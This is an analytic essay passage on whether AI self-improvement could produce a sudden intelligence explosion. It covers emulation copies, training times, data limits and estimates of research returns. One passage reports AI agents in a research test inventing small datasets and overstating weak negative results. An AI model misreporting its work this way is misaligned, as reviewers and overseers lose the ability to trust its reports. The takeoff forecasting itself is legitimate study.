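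Yudkowsky describes a more pessimistic scenario, which he calls the "intelligence fizzle". In it, a rebuilt copy of the great twentieth-century mathematician John von Neumann does much less interesting work than the original did, because the easy discoveries have already been made. Millions of von Neumanns achieve only logarithmically more than one, and most intelligence is either impossible to reproduce or not worth reproducing. However, the lack of easy discoveries would slow everyone, so a rebuilt von Neumann could achieve less than the original and still be far ahead of his new colleagues.

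### Whether genius is a small step from ordinary ability

An emulation project could move from ordinary to exceptional ability by scanning a different donor. A trained system isn't copied from a brain, so its developers must improve it until it reaches exceptional ability. Yudkowsky has argued that this distance is very short. In Scott Alexander's version of the argument, *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017), the gap between a mouse and a chimpanzee is immense, and the gap between an average person and Einstein is trivial by comparison. An AI that reached mouse level in 2020 and chimpanzee level in 2030 might therefore match an average person on 1 January 2040 and Einstein the next day.

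Grace (2015), in the AI Impacts essay *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, accepts that human brains are all very similar but rejects the conclusion that an AI that matches an ordinary brain will soon match an exceptional one. She imagines a yard full of rocket cars, some of which can barely move while others reach hundreds of miles an hour. A slow rocket car may only have a broken fuel tank, which its owner could repair in an afternoon because nearly all the design work for a fast car is already in it. A home-made car that matches its speed contains none of that work, and improving it as much could take two centuries.

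Human brains may differ in the same way. Harmful mutations keep appearing and natural selection keeps removing them, so people carry different numbers of them. If much of the variation in intelligence comes from these mutations, human ability would vary widely whether better minds were easy or hard to design. We could then infer very little from the range of human ability about how quickly AI developers could cross it.

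Grace's argument removes one reason to expect a quick crossing but does not show that the crossing would be slow. It also depends on how much human variation comes from harmful mutations. She offers no genetic evidence on this and claims only that, without knowing more, we should not think the possibility very unlikely.

One reader asked whether computers might quickly become better examples of the same design. Grace replied that it would be strange for a field to put so much effort into AI and end up with a good design that existed only in broken, easily repaired versions. This was a reasonable answer in 2015, but language models have weakened it. Developers have repeatedly made much better models by training broadly similar designs with more data and computing power, so the earlier models were in a sense poor examples of a good design. However, these improvements were not quick, and they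 required a great deal of new hardware.

Past progress has been much slower than Yudkowsky's two days in January. A program first beat a person in a chess tournament in 1967, and one beat the world champion in a match thirty years later. Progress in mathematics was faster. In 2020 OpenAI's GPT-3 got most two-digit multiplications wrong, and six years later OpenAI announced its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. Both advances were gradual, but people did nearly all the research behind them. If AI systems had made that research go ten times as fast, the six years of progress in mathematics would have taken about seven months, which counts as sudden.

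Shockley's hurdles may explain how a small difference in brains can produce a large difference in output. A researcher who is 38% better than a colleague at each of the eight hurdles will produce about 13 times as much, because the advantages multiply (1.38^8 ≈ 13). An AI that matched an ordinary researcher at everything might therefore need only a moderate all-round improvement to match an exceptional one. This supports Yudkowsky's case if the AI improves at every hurdle.

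For emulations, Grace's premise could even favour a sudden change. If people differ mainly because their brains have different faults, repairing the faults in an emulation might produce a better mind than any donor's. A generic brain, modelled on pooled data from many donors, might already lack many of these faults, since pooling would largely remove the rare ones. This is speculative, because mutations act while a brain is growing, and by adulthood their effects may be spread through billions of connections that nobody knows how to correct.

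### One volunteer and a million copies

Exceptional people are rare, but the argument for a sudden explosion requires only one, because every copy of that person would be just as exceptional. *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff* uses this reasoning when it describes a workforce of copied engineers as equivalent to "tens or hundreds of millions of Einsteins and von Neumanns".

Finding the volunteer could be difficult. The scanning methods described earlier work only on a dead brain, and few researchers would agree to die while doing their best work. A project might have to settle for someone old or dying, whose best work was decades in the past.

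A project could also try to get more out of an ordinary donor. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, suggests saving an emulation regularly and finding the moment when it worked best. For each short task, the project would start a fresh copy from that moment and delete it afterward, so that no copy got tired or bored. Shulman thinks this might increase output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour. Research takes much longer, but he suggests saving the emulation again once it has learned what the research requires, then using copies of that version for the short steps.

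Experiments on copies could bring larger gains. A project could teach thousands or millions of copies by different methods, keep the best performers and start the next round from them. It could also alter the emulation software to imitate the effects of drugs or surgery, though Shulman expects most such changes to leave the emulation impaired or mentally ill. Repeated selection might eventually turn an ordinary mind into a very good one, but it would require either emulations willing to be deleted in enormous numbers or owners who did not care whether the emulations consented.

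The main objection to a workforce made from one person is that its members, like copies of one AI model, would share the same blind spots. Suppose a problem needs an unusual idea, and each researcher has a 5% chance of thinking of it. If 100 researchers think independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95^100, or more than 99%. If success depends entirely on a person's kind of mind, 100 copies of one person either all succeed or all fail, and the chance stays at 5%. The chance for real copies would be somewhere in between, because they would read different things and try different approaches.

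This objection is weaker for work that mostly needs skill and persistence, such as making a program run faster, and a great deal of AI research is like that. A project could also scan several people. In the example, using five independent minds instead of one raises the chance of success from 5% to 23%. Copying only one person has a benefit too, because the copies start with the same motives. Shulman expects this to help them trust one another and work towards a common goal.

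### Strong at some steps and weak at others

Trained AI is hard to place on a scale from ordinary to exceptional. The developer that announced the Navier–Stokes solution seems to have an AI that can match the best mathematicians. But in a test published the month before, AI agents failed at research that good human teams had managed.

In that test, described in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. They gave each question to an agent running on Anthropic's Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model use, further credit for experiments and full web access. The agents could not look up the answers because the papers were not public. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers as they would any conference submission.

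The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. One paper scored 3 out of 4 for originality, so the agents did not simply lack ideas. They proposed directions much like those of the original authors, then dismissed them after tests on small datasets, some of which the agents had made up.

The agents' failures correspond closely to Shockley's hurdles. The researchers had supplied a good problem, and the agents could do the technical work. But the agents presented weak negative results as substantial findings, and they stopped before using half of their model budget, although their papers did not meet their own standards. The reviewers found the writing dense and unclear, and the papers exceeded the conference's length limit. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents mostly added caveats instead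 of changing the research.

A famous mathematical problem removes several of these hurdles. The problem is already chosen, everyone agrees that a solution would be worth having, and a proof is finished when it is correct. An agent that is superb at making progress but poor at judging what matters can therefore do very well. The same agent may produce almost nothing of value in open-ended research, where output depends on clearing every hurdle.

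Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. They might also have preferred their own approach to the question. Other AI-written papers have passed blind review. One of three papers from the system AI Scientist-v2 scored above the acceptance threshold for a 2025 workshop, and the company Intology reported that a major conference had accepted a paper its system Zochi wrote with some human help. Kirgis and colleagues answer that conference reviewing depends partly on luck, and that a developer can submit many papers and report only the successes. They plan to repeat their test with newer models, including Anthropic's Opus 5, and the current result could soon be out of date.

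They also repeated one of the two tasks with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, using OpenAI's own agent software, and it made nearly all the same mistakes. This suggests that mixing models from different companies may not avoid shared blind spots, though it is only one run. The blind spots were unusual because the AI reviewers noticed many of the faults that the human experts later found, and never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds. More copies could find the faults, but the agents still did not know what to do about them.

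Such uneven ability could lead to a sudden jump. A system might be ten times as good as an average researcher at making progress, but only a tenth as good at recognising a worthwhile result and a tenth as good at learning from criticism. If it is average at everything else, its overall talent is 10 × 0.1 × 0.1, or a tenth of an average researcher's. Raising its two weak abilities to average would increase its talent a hundredfold, to ten times the average researcher's, and its developer could give the improvement to every copy at once.

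The gain would be smaller if people were already making up for the system's weaknesses. A human researcher who chooses the questions and judges the results can get a lot of useful work out of such a system long before it can manage alone. The improvement would then free the system from relying on a human supervisor, who can read only a limited number of papers a day.

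## How long a digital mind takes to develop

A newborn has a human brain but cannot do research. It spends about two decades learning what most adults know, and future scientists then study for several more years before they do original work. A generic brain emulation would start out knowing as little as a newborn, so its makers could have a working brain and still be thirty years away from a researcher. An emulation scanned from an adult would skip this period of learning.

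In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing proposed simulating a child's mind and then educating it, which he thought might be easier than programming an adult mind. He compared the child's brain to a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", and hoped that people could program that mechanism. As a first approximation, he assumed that educating the machine would take about as much work as educating a human child. If the machine also learned at a child's pace, its education would take about as long.

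A commenter on the Lifeboat Foundation's *How Could WBE+AGI be Easier than AGI Alone?* (2013) applied similar reasoning to emulation. Since scanners can only copy dead tissue, the commenter thought it might be easier to emulate something like an embryo's brain, let it grow and teach it like a child. The commenter expected the teaching to probably take years, because engineers who had copied the brain without understanding it would struggle to speed it up. This seems to overstate the difficulty, since a computer can solve the same equations faster without anyone understanding what they do, up to the limits set by its chips and the links between them.

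### The arithmetic of an upbringing

Thirty years is about 10^9 seconds. At Carlsmith's figure of 10^15 FLOP/s for matching a brain's abilities, a whole upbringing takes

10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOP

where FLOP without the "/s" is a total number of operations. Running the mind faster uses the same total in less time. The table gives the waiting time, along with the speed limits estimated earlier for a detailed emulation.

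| Speed-up | Time for 30 years of experience | Hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 years | 20,000 H100s |
| 5 | 6 years | 20,000 H100s, if they work efficiently |
| 9 | 3.3 years | The most that 20,000 H100s could reach |
| 48 | 7.5 months | The most that 200,000 H100s could reach |
| 1,000 | 11 days | None yet known for a whole brain |

By the standards of AI companies, 10^24 FLOP is a small amount. Epoch AI estimates that the largest training run it knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, enough for 500 upbringings. Newer models have probably used more.

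A detailed emulation would need far more computing than Carlsmith's figure implies. Running one for thirty years at 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s would take 1.4 × 10^28 FLOP, 28 times the total used to train Grok 4. Updating each synapse only when a signal reaches it, and using less precise numbers, would reduce this to about 6.5 × 10^26 FLOP, close to the Grok 4 total. Renting 20,000 chips for six years, at $40,000 an hour for all of them, would cost about $2.1 billion. A large AI company could afford that, so the six-year wait is a bigger obstacle than the price.

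### Training a brain-like learner

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, used the 10^24 figure in a 2020 draft report on when transformative AI would arrive. She called it the "lifetime anchor" and multiplied it by about 1,000, partly because trained systems need much more data than a child does. The result is about 10^27 FLOP, or twice Grok 4's total. She gave this method only 5% of the weight in her forecast.

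Steven Byrnes, who studies how AI might come to work like a brain, thought it deserved more. In *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* (2021), he worked out what would follow from four assumptions, none of which he fully accepted:

1. Human intelligence comes from a powerful learning algorithm.
2. That algorithm is fundamentally different from today's neural networks.
3. People could understand it, but nobody does yet.
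4. Researchers will eventually find it and use it to build transformative AI.

On these assumptions, he expected the machine to need much less computing than a simulated brain, which would put Cotra's multiplier well below 1. A programmer who understands what a circuit does can replace it with something simpler. For example, if thirty neurons only send a wave of activity round in a loop, one line of code that calculates a sine wave could replace them.

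Byrnes estimated the training time from AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that learned to play the video game StarCraft II. AlphaStar's training took 10^23 FLOP and 14 days. At the same rate, an upbringing of 10^24 FLOP would take 140 days, and the learner would go through nearly 80 seconds of experience every second. No H100 fleet could run a detailed emulation that fast, but Byrnes had in mind a rewritten algorithm, which need not update every neuron 10,000 times a second.

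The 140-day estimate assumes that the work would divide among chips as well as AlphaStar's did. One published comparison suggested that supercomputers could barely run a brain in real time, because signals between chips would slow them down. Byrnes replied that most of the brain's connections are short. If 400 chips each held a cube of brain 13.5 millimetres wide, most signals would stay on one chip, and he estimated that traffic between chips would be about a thousandth of what the comparison assumed. His calculation is rough, because two ways of estimating one of its inputs differed by a factor of 17.

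Engineers would also have to turn the new algorithm into a reliable product. Neural networks took about seven years to get from AlexNet, the image-recognition program that revived interest in them in 2012, to GPT-2, a language model with over a billion parameters, in 2019. Byrnes guessed three to six years for a brain-like algorithm, because the chips, money and trained staff already exist. (A commenter reported that a team of three had turned a new algorithm into fast, working software in under a year, though it was small enough to run on an old laptop.)

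Byrnes thought one or two full-length training runs might be enough, because OpenAI had chosen GPT-3's settings by testing smaller models and then trained the full-size model once. Two runs of 140 days take about nine months. Adding the engineering time brings the total to roughly four to seven years after somebody discovers the algorithm. Byrnes himself said only that less than ten years was plausible, meaning a probability above 25%.

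As he recognised, his count of full runs leaves out a lot of smaller work. Denain and Wu (2026) report in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that AI companies also spend computing power on experiments, on generating data and on models they never release. The final run comes after a long search, and developing a brain-like learner would probably require a similar one.

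A fast learner would also have trouble finding a teacher. To a child running at 80 times human speed, a teacher's ten-second answer would seem to take 13 minutes. Byrnes expected programmers to avoid this by using videos, books and virtual worlds, which a computer can run through at any speed, and adding a little real-world practice at the end. This may work for a learner that its designers understand, but an emulated infant may need company as much as a human infant does, and the first one would have no other fast minds to talk to.

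A digital mind may need less than thirty years of experience. Byrnes pointed out that the cleverest 15-year-olds program better than most adults, and that they have not spent every minute learning. A digital mind running at five times human speed would gain fifteen years of experience in three years.

### One education for every copy

Every copy of a digital mind inherits its education, so the owners can spread the cost across the copies. With 1,000 copies, the $2.1 billion would come to $2.1 million per copy.

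Copies could also share the early years and then specialise. Suppose one mind learns for twenty years, and ten copies of it then spend ten years each on different subjects. This would take 20 + 10 × 10 = 120 years of experience in total, instead of the 300 needed for ten separate upbringings. Specialising would also reduce the problem of shared blind spots, though the ten would still share their first twenty years.

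A long upbringing mostly delays brain-level AI rather than slowing what comes after it. A digital infant cannot do an adult's mental work, so it is not yet brain-level AI, and the one-year test for a sudden change starts when it matures. Computing power keeps growing in the meantime, and this hardware overhang makes the eventual jump larger. If the project's computing power grew 2.5-fold a year, after six years it could run about 240 copies of the mind instead of one.

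People would at least have warning of the jump. A mind learning at five times human speed would take more than three years to get from the level of a small child to that of a university student, and its owners could test it throughout. It might also do useful work well before it was ready for research.

### Whether copies can pool what they learn

AI training already combines the experience of many copies of a model. Developers put the same model on thousands of chips and give each chip different text. In each round, every chip calculates how the model's parameters should change to predict its text better. The chips then average these changes and apply the average to every copy, so each copy learns from the text given to all of them.

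A 100-day training run on 20 trillion tokens covers as much text as a person could read in about 120,000 years without a break. If each training step used ten million tokens, the run would take two million steps, about one every four seconds. The model would gain enormous experience, but it would still have to take these steps in order.

Byrnes and a commenter discussed whether copies of a brain-like learner could learn separately and then be combined. Byrnes imagined ten copies of a model like an eight-year-old's brain, each spending an hour on a different activity, such as reading about trucks, watching a programme about baking or building a sandcastle in virtual reality. He asked whether engineers could merge them into one mind that had learned as much as if it had done all ten activities in turn. He expected a machine-learning engineer to say yes at once, and a biologist to say that brains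 did not evolve to do this.

The commenter replied that animals cannot split and merge, so the fact that they don't is no evidence about whether their learning algorithms would allow it. That is fair, but it doesn't settle whether the algorithms would. Byrnes thought pooling would work to some extent, especially between very different subjects. Within a subject, some lessons have to come before others, such as multiplication before exponents.

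Suppose that a share q of the upbringing has to happen in order, and that n copies can divide the rest perfectly. The time needed is then

30 years × (q + (1 − q)/n)

| Share that must come in order | 10 copies | 1,000 copies | 1,000 copies at 5 times human speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.7 years | 3 years | 7 months |
| 30% | 11 years | 9 years | 22 months |
| 50% | 16.5 years | 15 years | 3 years |

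If half the lessons must come in order, going from 10 copies to 1,000 saves little time. Nobody has measured what share of a brain-like learner's lessons must come in order. The commenter cited an image-recognition network that needed 117,000 steps when trained on small batches but 3,000 when each step used all the pictures. A similar 39-fold saving would cut thirty years to about nine months. But the order in which a network sees pictures matters little, so the saving may not carry over to subjects like mathematics that must be taught in a certain order.

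Pooling also gives diminishing returns within each round. Once a batch is large enough to show clearly how the model should change, adding more examples usually alters the correction very little. Larger batches are useful for harder and more varied tasks, so a general learner could probably use more copies than one that only recognises images.

AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and similar games, learned chess in about four hours by playing a great many games against itself at once and pooling the results. It still had to improve through many successive rounds, because the games were only as good as the current version of the program, and even a million games between beginners do not contain what a strong player needs to learn next. The rounds went quickly because a computer can play a game of chess in very little time.

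It is much less certain that emulations could pool what they learn. Two copies that learned different things might have changed the same synapse in opposite directions, and averaging those changes could damage both memories. Emulations that could not merge would have to teach one another by talking, as people do.

### Training and testing each new generation

A copy of a digital mind keeps what the original learned, but a successor with a different design may have to learn from scratch. If every improved AI needs months of training and testing, the first mature mind cannot lead to a rapid series of better ones, however fast it thinks.

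A blogger replying to Naam in 2014 gave an example of the delay. Suppose the first AI fills 10,000 computers and has 1,000 ideas for improving itself. Each idea needs ten hours of training, an hour of assessment and an hour of checks that nothing else has got worse. With only one set of computers, the AI must test the ideas one at a time:

1,000 × 12 hours = 12,000 hours ≈ 1.4 years

for a single round of improvement.

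The result depends heavily on having only one machine. The same blogger expected that ten years later an AI of this kind would need only 100 computers. The original 10,000 could then test 100 ideas at once and finish in five days. An AI could also test each idea for one hour, then run the full 12-hour test on only the best 50. The round would then take 1,600 hours, or 67 days, even on one machine. The AI might discard some good ideas this way, but a person running the tests would face the same choice.

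The full training run is harder to divide up. The research group Forethought studied this problem in *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which it describes as a rough research note. The note starts from an estimate that AI software must double in efficiency about five times before the pace of progress doubles. To double the pace of the whole cycle, developers must also halve the training time. They can use one further doubling in efficiency to train an equally capable model with half the computing, instead of a better model with the same amount. Doubling the pace then requires six doublings in efficiency instead of five, so acceleration takes about 20% longer.

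Forethought's spreadsheet model gives a much larger delay. It assumes that AI has just taken over all AI research, that its software is doubling in efficiency roughly every month, and that training the latest AI system took either 30 or 100 days. The table shows how many months pass before efficiency becomes infinite. In practice, this is the time until progress reaches some limit that the spreadsheet leaves out.

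| Doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | 30-day first run | 100-day first run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

The top row is closest to Forethought's best guess of five doublings. In that row, the explosion takes eight months without retraining and over two years with 100-day training runs. By this model, retraining could make a sudden explosion gradual even though progress would keep accelerating.

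The two results differ because the 20% estimate assumes developers gradually shorten their training runs as research speeds up, while the spreadsheet assumes full automation arrives when runs are still long. So the spreadsheet is a better guide if automation comes as a surprise. Its exact figures deserve little weight, because the note's text and tables give different figures for how much the model improves in the first 200 days.

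In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) calls the time needed for one round of improvement the "generation time". In Solomonoff's model, ability becomes infinite within four years because each round takes half as long as the last. Ord shows that if the generation time cannot fall below some minimum, only a limited number of rounds fit into any finite period, so ability stays finite however much each round adds.

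But a change can be sudden without being infinite. If each round takes at least three months, at most four rounds fit into a year. Four rounds that each doubled the AI's research ability would multiply it by 16, while four tenfold gains would multiply it by 10,000. A minimum time per round therefore limits how sudden an explosion can be only if the gain per round is also limited.

Ord points out that the time one round of improvement takes depends greatly on what is being improved. An AI can rewrite the instructions and tools around a model in seconds. Designing a better method of pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of data, takes months, and replacing the machines that print the most advanced chips could take decades. He expects the fastest kinds of improvement to soon stop producing gains if the model itself stays the same.

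### How long training takes now

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, report that training runs can take three months or more. They think training is probably the most important of the slow steps in AI research, but say there is no direct evidence on how much such steps would hold back progress.

Runs have been getting longer. Epoch AI found that the training time of leading language models had grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. It expected this to stop around 2027, because runs longer than about nine months are wasteful. A developer who starts early gives the chips more time to work, but is stuck with older methods and hardware. If efficiency grows at a rate g, the amount of training that a run of length d achieves by a fixed date is proportional to

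d × e^(−g × d)

which is largest when d = 1/g. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve threefold a year and that the hardware a given sum can buy improves 1.35-fold, or about fourfold together. This makes g about 1.4 a year and the best length 8.6 months.

The same formula suggests that an explosion would shorten training runs. If algorithms improved ten times as fast, the best length would fall to about 32 days, because a longer run would be out of date before it finished. This favours Forethought's 30-day case over its 100-day case. However, a developer with a fixed number of chips would put less computing into each model if its runs were shorter.

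Developers can also improve a model without starting again. Chan and colleagues mention post-training, in which developers train a model further after its long first stage, often by rewarding successful attempts. More efficient training would also let a new system reach a given ability sooner. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far either approach can go.

Learning after deployment could further reduce the need for retraining. In *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), Forethought says that models already learn from material in their context window using far fewer examples than they need when training from scratch, though this ability still has large weaknesses. It expects the ability to improve greatly during an intelligence explosion. But Ord warns that an AI could get a perfect score on a leading test of long tasks and still be unable to keep learning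 as it works.

Safety testing could also set a minimum generation time. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider limiting how much capabilities may increase in a given period. If a rule required three months of testing before an AI could work on its successor, there could be at most four generations a year, even if training took only a day.

### Whether a shortage of data would slow it down

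A commenter on Byrnes's post guessed that a person hears, reads and thinks about a billion words in a lifetime. A training run on 20 trillion tokens uses at least ten thousand times as many. A brain-like learner would therefore have plenty to read, but today's systems may run short of text. Chan and colleagues report that the supply of internet data is growing too slowly to support even the current pace of progress after 2028.

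In mathematics and programming, models can make their own training data, because a program can quickly check which of their attempts succeeded. In biology, checking an attempt may require a slow and expensive experiment.

Forethought argues that a shortage of data would slow an explosion but not prevent it from accelerating. Better software lets a model learn the same things from less data, and researchers can use the same data in many experiments. Forethought still expects two problems. Developers now improve their data by paying experts to demonstrate their work, but no human can demonstrate superhuman work, so AI systems would have to produce better examples themselves. The systems would also be worse at using their own inventions, because today's models learned about current AI methods from millions of articles and programs that people wrote, and a new method would not have been written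 about yet.

Forethought thinks these delays would lengthen each new generation by about the same proportion. Suppose successive generations would have taken 6 months, 3 months, 1.5 months and so on, for a total of 12 months. If each took 50% longer, they would take 9, 4.5, 2.25 months and so on, for a total of 18 months, and progress would still accelerate. Forethought would be surprised if the shortage more than doubled the length of an explosion, but even a 50% delay takes this example well past the one-year threshold. The proportion might also not stay the same, because checking the examples might become harder as the systems move further beyond human ability.

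Sceptics expect longer delays. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* quotes Tom Reed, a former researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, who argues that much of the necessary data does not exist. AI research includes running huge groups of chips and judging which experiments are worth doing, and people learn these skills through experience and seldom write down what they learn. Reed thinks that even if every employee of the chip maker TSMC wore a camera and explained their work, developers would need months of recordings, and their first attempt to use them would fail. He expects such problems to add several years.

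Peter McIntyre, whose company builds practice tasks for AI models, told Transformer that a lack of human experts already limits his work. To train models to resist malicious instructions, for example, he needs people who are very good at attacking models, and there are few to hire. Tom Davidson of Forethought is more confident that companies will pay for whatever data they need. Companies already spend billions of dollars a year on data from outside suppliers, though they cannot quickly increase the number of experts by spending more.

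Davidson also replies that AI could discover a much better way of learning. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, so learning from little data is possible. Forethought adds that a good learning method tends to work in new fields, even when the skills learned with it do not. AlphaZero mastered both chess and Go with the same method, and human brains evolved among hunters but can learn string theory. If automated researchers found such a method early in an explosion, the data shortage would matter much less. Reed doubts that they would, because he thinks they will be worst at inventing new approaches.

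Pooling could also help here. Forethought calculates that if 1,000 people in each job recorded their work for four months, an AI would have about 300 years of experience to learn from. That might be enough for jobs in which people learn the results of their decisions within days. But each person's recording would cover only four months, so the AI would never see one person start a two-year research project, discover that the original idea was wrong and recover from the mistake. Much AI research gives results faster than that, so the lack of longer recordings would hinder improvements to AI software less than the automation of work whose success takes years to judge.

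## Whether each improvement speeds up the next

A workforce of mature, talented copies sets off an intelligence explosion only if its discoveries speed up its research more than the growing difficulty of making new discoveries slows it down. Shulman described this balance in *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff* with three quantities. The stock of knowledge, s, is the number of researcher-years that have gone into improving the software. The hardware, h, is the computing power the project owns. The efficiency, e, is the number of researchers that one unit of hardware can run.

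The project runs h × e researchers, so knowledge grows at the rate

ds/dt = h × e

Shulman said only that e depends on s, and a reader asked under the post for somebody to explain the idea in equations. The simplest assumption is a power law:

e = k × s^r

Here k is a constant and r is the returns to research. When total research effort doubles once, efficiency doubles r times. Putting the two equations together gives

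ds/dt = h × k × s^r

If r is below 1, efficiency keeps growing, but each doubling takes longer than the last. If r is exactly 1, growth is exponential and every doubling takes the same time. If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and efficiency in the equation becomes infinite on a definite date.

Suppose the AI workforce, at its starting rate, would do as much research on the software in its first year as everyone had done before then. The table shows how long each tenfold gain in efficiency would take.

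| r | First tenfold gain | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 18 years | 180 years | 1,800 years |
| 1 | 2.3 years | 2.3 years | 2.3 years |
| 1.5 | 1.1 years | 6 months | 2.8 months |

Adding hardware multiplies the rate of progress by a constant. With ten times as much hardware, each duration in the table shrinks to a tenth, but the pattern stays the same. Whether each improvement comes faster than the last therefore depends on r, not on the amount of hardware.

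Shulman, by contrast, thought that steady doubling would need a different relation between e and s for each amount of hardware, and that ten times as much hardware would bring "an immediate explosion". But by the equation, r = 1 gives steady doubling on any amount of hardware. His claim makes more sense for a project in which people still do most of the research, because doubling software efficiency then hardly changes the total effort. Extra hardware brings forward the day when the copies outnumber the staff, and after that, whether progress speeds up depends on r.

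The amount of hardware still greatly affects whether progress falls within the one-year threshold for a sudden explosion. With r = 1 and ten times the hardware, a thousandfold gain takes about eight months, which is sudden even though each doubling takes as long as the last. Even with r = 0.5, a hundred times the hardware would bring the first tenfold gain in about two months. The second would then take almost two years and the third 18 years, so progress would be sudden at first and then slow down for a long time.

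### Where the parallel penalty enters

Shulman's equation treats a thousand researchers working for one year as equal to one researcher working for a thousand years. The version that economists use adds the parallel penalty, λ, and a separate number, β, for how much harder ideas get as software improves:

dA/dt = c × A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the quality of the software, E is the research workforce and c is a constant. Once AI does all the research, software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many researchers on the same chips, so E grows in proportion to A. The percentage growth rate of A is then proportional to

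A^(λ−β)

which rises over time if λ is larger than β. Dividing one by the other gives r = λ/β, and growth accelerates when r is above 1. Shulman's equation is the case in which λ = 1.

The ratio r determines whether growth accelerates, but how quickly it accelerates depends on the difference between λ and β. Two estimates with the same r can therefore imply very different dates.

### Naam's doubling that runs out

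In 2014 Naam gave an example in which self-improvement fades away because he assumed that a mind twice as intelligent is four times as hard to design. He based this assumption on computational chemistry, where even the fastest approximate methods need four times the work for a problem twice as large.

A team with an intelligence of 1 builds an AI with an intelligence of 2. The AI is twice as able as its makers, so it can solve a design problem twice as hard. But twice the difficulty buys only √2 times the intelligence, a gain of 41% (Naam says 40%). The successor is 1.41 times as able as its own maker, so it achieves a gain of √1.41, or 19%. The next gain is 9%, and the sequence approaches

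2 × 1.41 × 1.19 × 1.09 × … = 4

All the self-improvement together amounts to one doubling, from 2 to 4.

If difficulty grows as intelligence to the power p, the total gain is 2^(1/(p−1)), which depends strongly on p. With p = 1.5 the AI improves fourfold before the gains die out, and with p = 1.1 it improves about a thousandfold. Naam concludes that there is no takeoff unless difficulty grows linearly or almost linearly.

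Naam's ceiling also comes from giving each AI one attempt of fixed length. In Shulman's equation, the researchers keep working and build on everything that earlier ones learned. Naam's square law then corresponds to r = 0.5, and efficiency rises by the same absolute amount each year. Each doubling takes longer than the last, but there is no ceiling. Neither version produces runaway growth, so Naam's conclusion follows from his assumption. However, he chose the square by analogy with molecules, which is very weak evidence about how hard AI is to design.

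### What the estimates of r measure

Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast the research effort behind it has grown. If the number of software researchers doubles once while software efficiency doubles twice, r is about 2. The software researchers were already working in parallel, so the estimate includes any productivity they lost by doing so.

The most widely used figures come from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a post that Epoch AI published in 2025. The figures cover three subfields of AI, with research labour measured by the number of different people publishing papers in a field. Chan and colleagues report central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90% intervals are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, so two of the three include values below 1.

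Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that software improvements could plausibly produce faster and faster progress even if the stock of hardware stayed fixed. Forethought's work on retraining assumes that the pace of progress doubles after about five doublings of efficiency, which means λ − β = 0.2 in the economists' equation. The value of r would then be 1.25 with no parallel penalty (λ = 1) and 1.67 with λ = 0.5.

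Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, get a lower figure by counting more kinds of research input. They estimate that the efficiency of AI algorithms triples each year. The staff of leading AI companies has grown two- to threefold a year and the stock of chips 3.3-fold, so they assume that research inputs also triple. Equal growth in efficiency and inputs gives a return of 1, exactly the threshold above which each improvement speeds up the next.

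| Source of the estimate | Evidence | r | Parallel penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naam, 2014 example | Analogy with chemistry | 0.5 | Left out |
| Ho and Whitfill | Authors and efficiency in three subfields | 1.2 to 1.9 | Included, but the fit shows none |
| Forethought | Five doublings to double the pace | 1.25 or 1.67 | Left out in 1.25, λ = 0.5 in 1.67 |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Growth in staff, chips and efficiency | 1 | Included |

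The return of 1 is imprecise. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of yearly algorithmic progress that range from 1.5-fold for small models to tenfold for the whole process of building a model. If their figure for inputs is kept, tenfold progress would make the return 2.1, while 2.5-fold progress, one estimate for the largest models, would make it 0.8. Published estimates of algorithmic progress therefore imply returns both above and below the threshold of 1.

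Chan and colleagues give several reasons to distrust their own estimates. Computing power grew rapidly throughout the period, so some of the gains attributed to researchers may have come from larger machines. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, helps much more at large scale than at small scale. With a fixed stock of chips, r could therefore be lower than past data suggest. But r could also be higher than estimated, because most estimates leave out improvements made after pretraining and treat a cleverer researcher as equivalent to a larger number of ordinary ones.

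Counting authors is also a poor way to measure effort. A narrow definition of a field misses people in neighbouring fields whose ideas helped, and a broad one includes people who contributed nothing. This distorts r whenever the number of people counted grows at a different rate from the number who contributed. The studies also track how much computing it takes to train a model, but the equation depends on the number of copies, which is determined by how much computing it takes to run one.

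### From r to a date

Chan and colleagues average the three subfields to get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which makes r about 1.4. They start with recent estimates that training efficiency doubles every 4.5 months. Each doubling then takes about 76% as long as the last:

4.5 + 3.4 + 2.6 + 2.0 + … months

After eight or nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress is ten times as fast, so a year's worth of progress at today's pace takes about five weeks. If nothing slowed the doublings, the whole series would take 19 months, and every later doubling would fall in the last two months.

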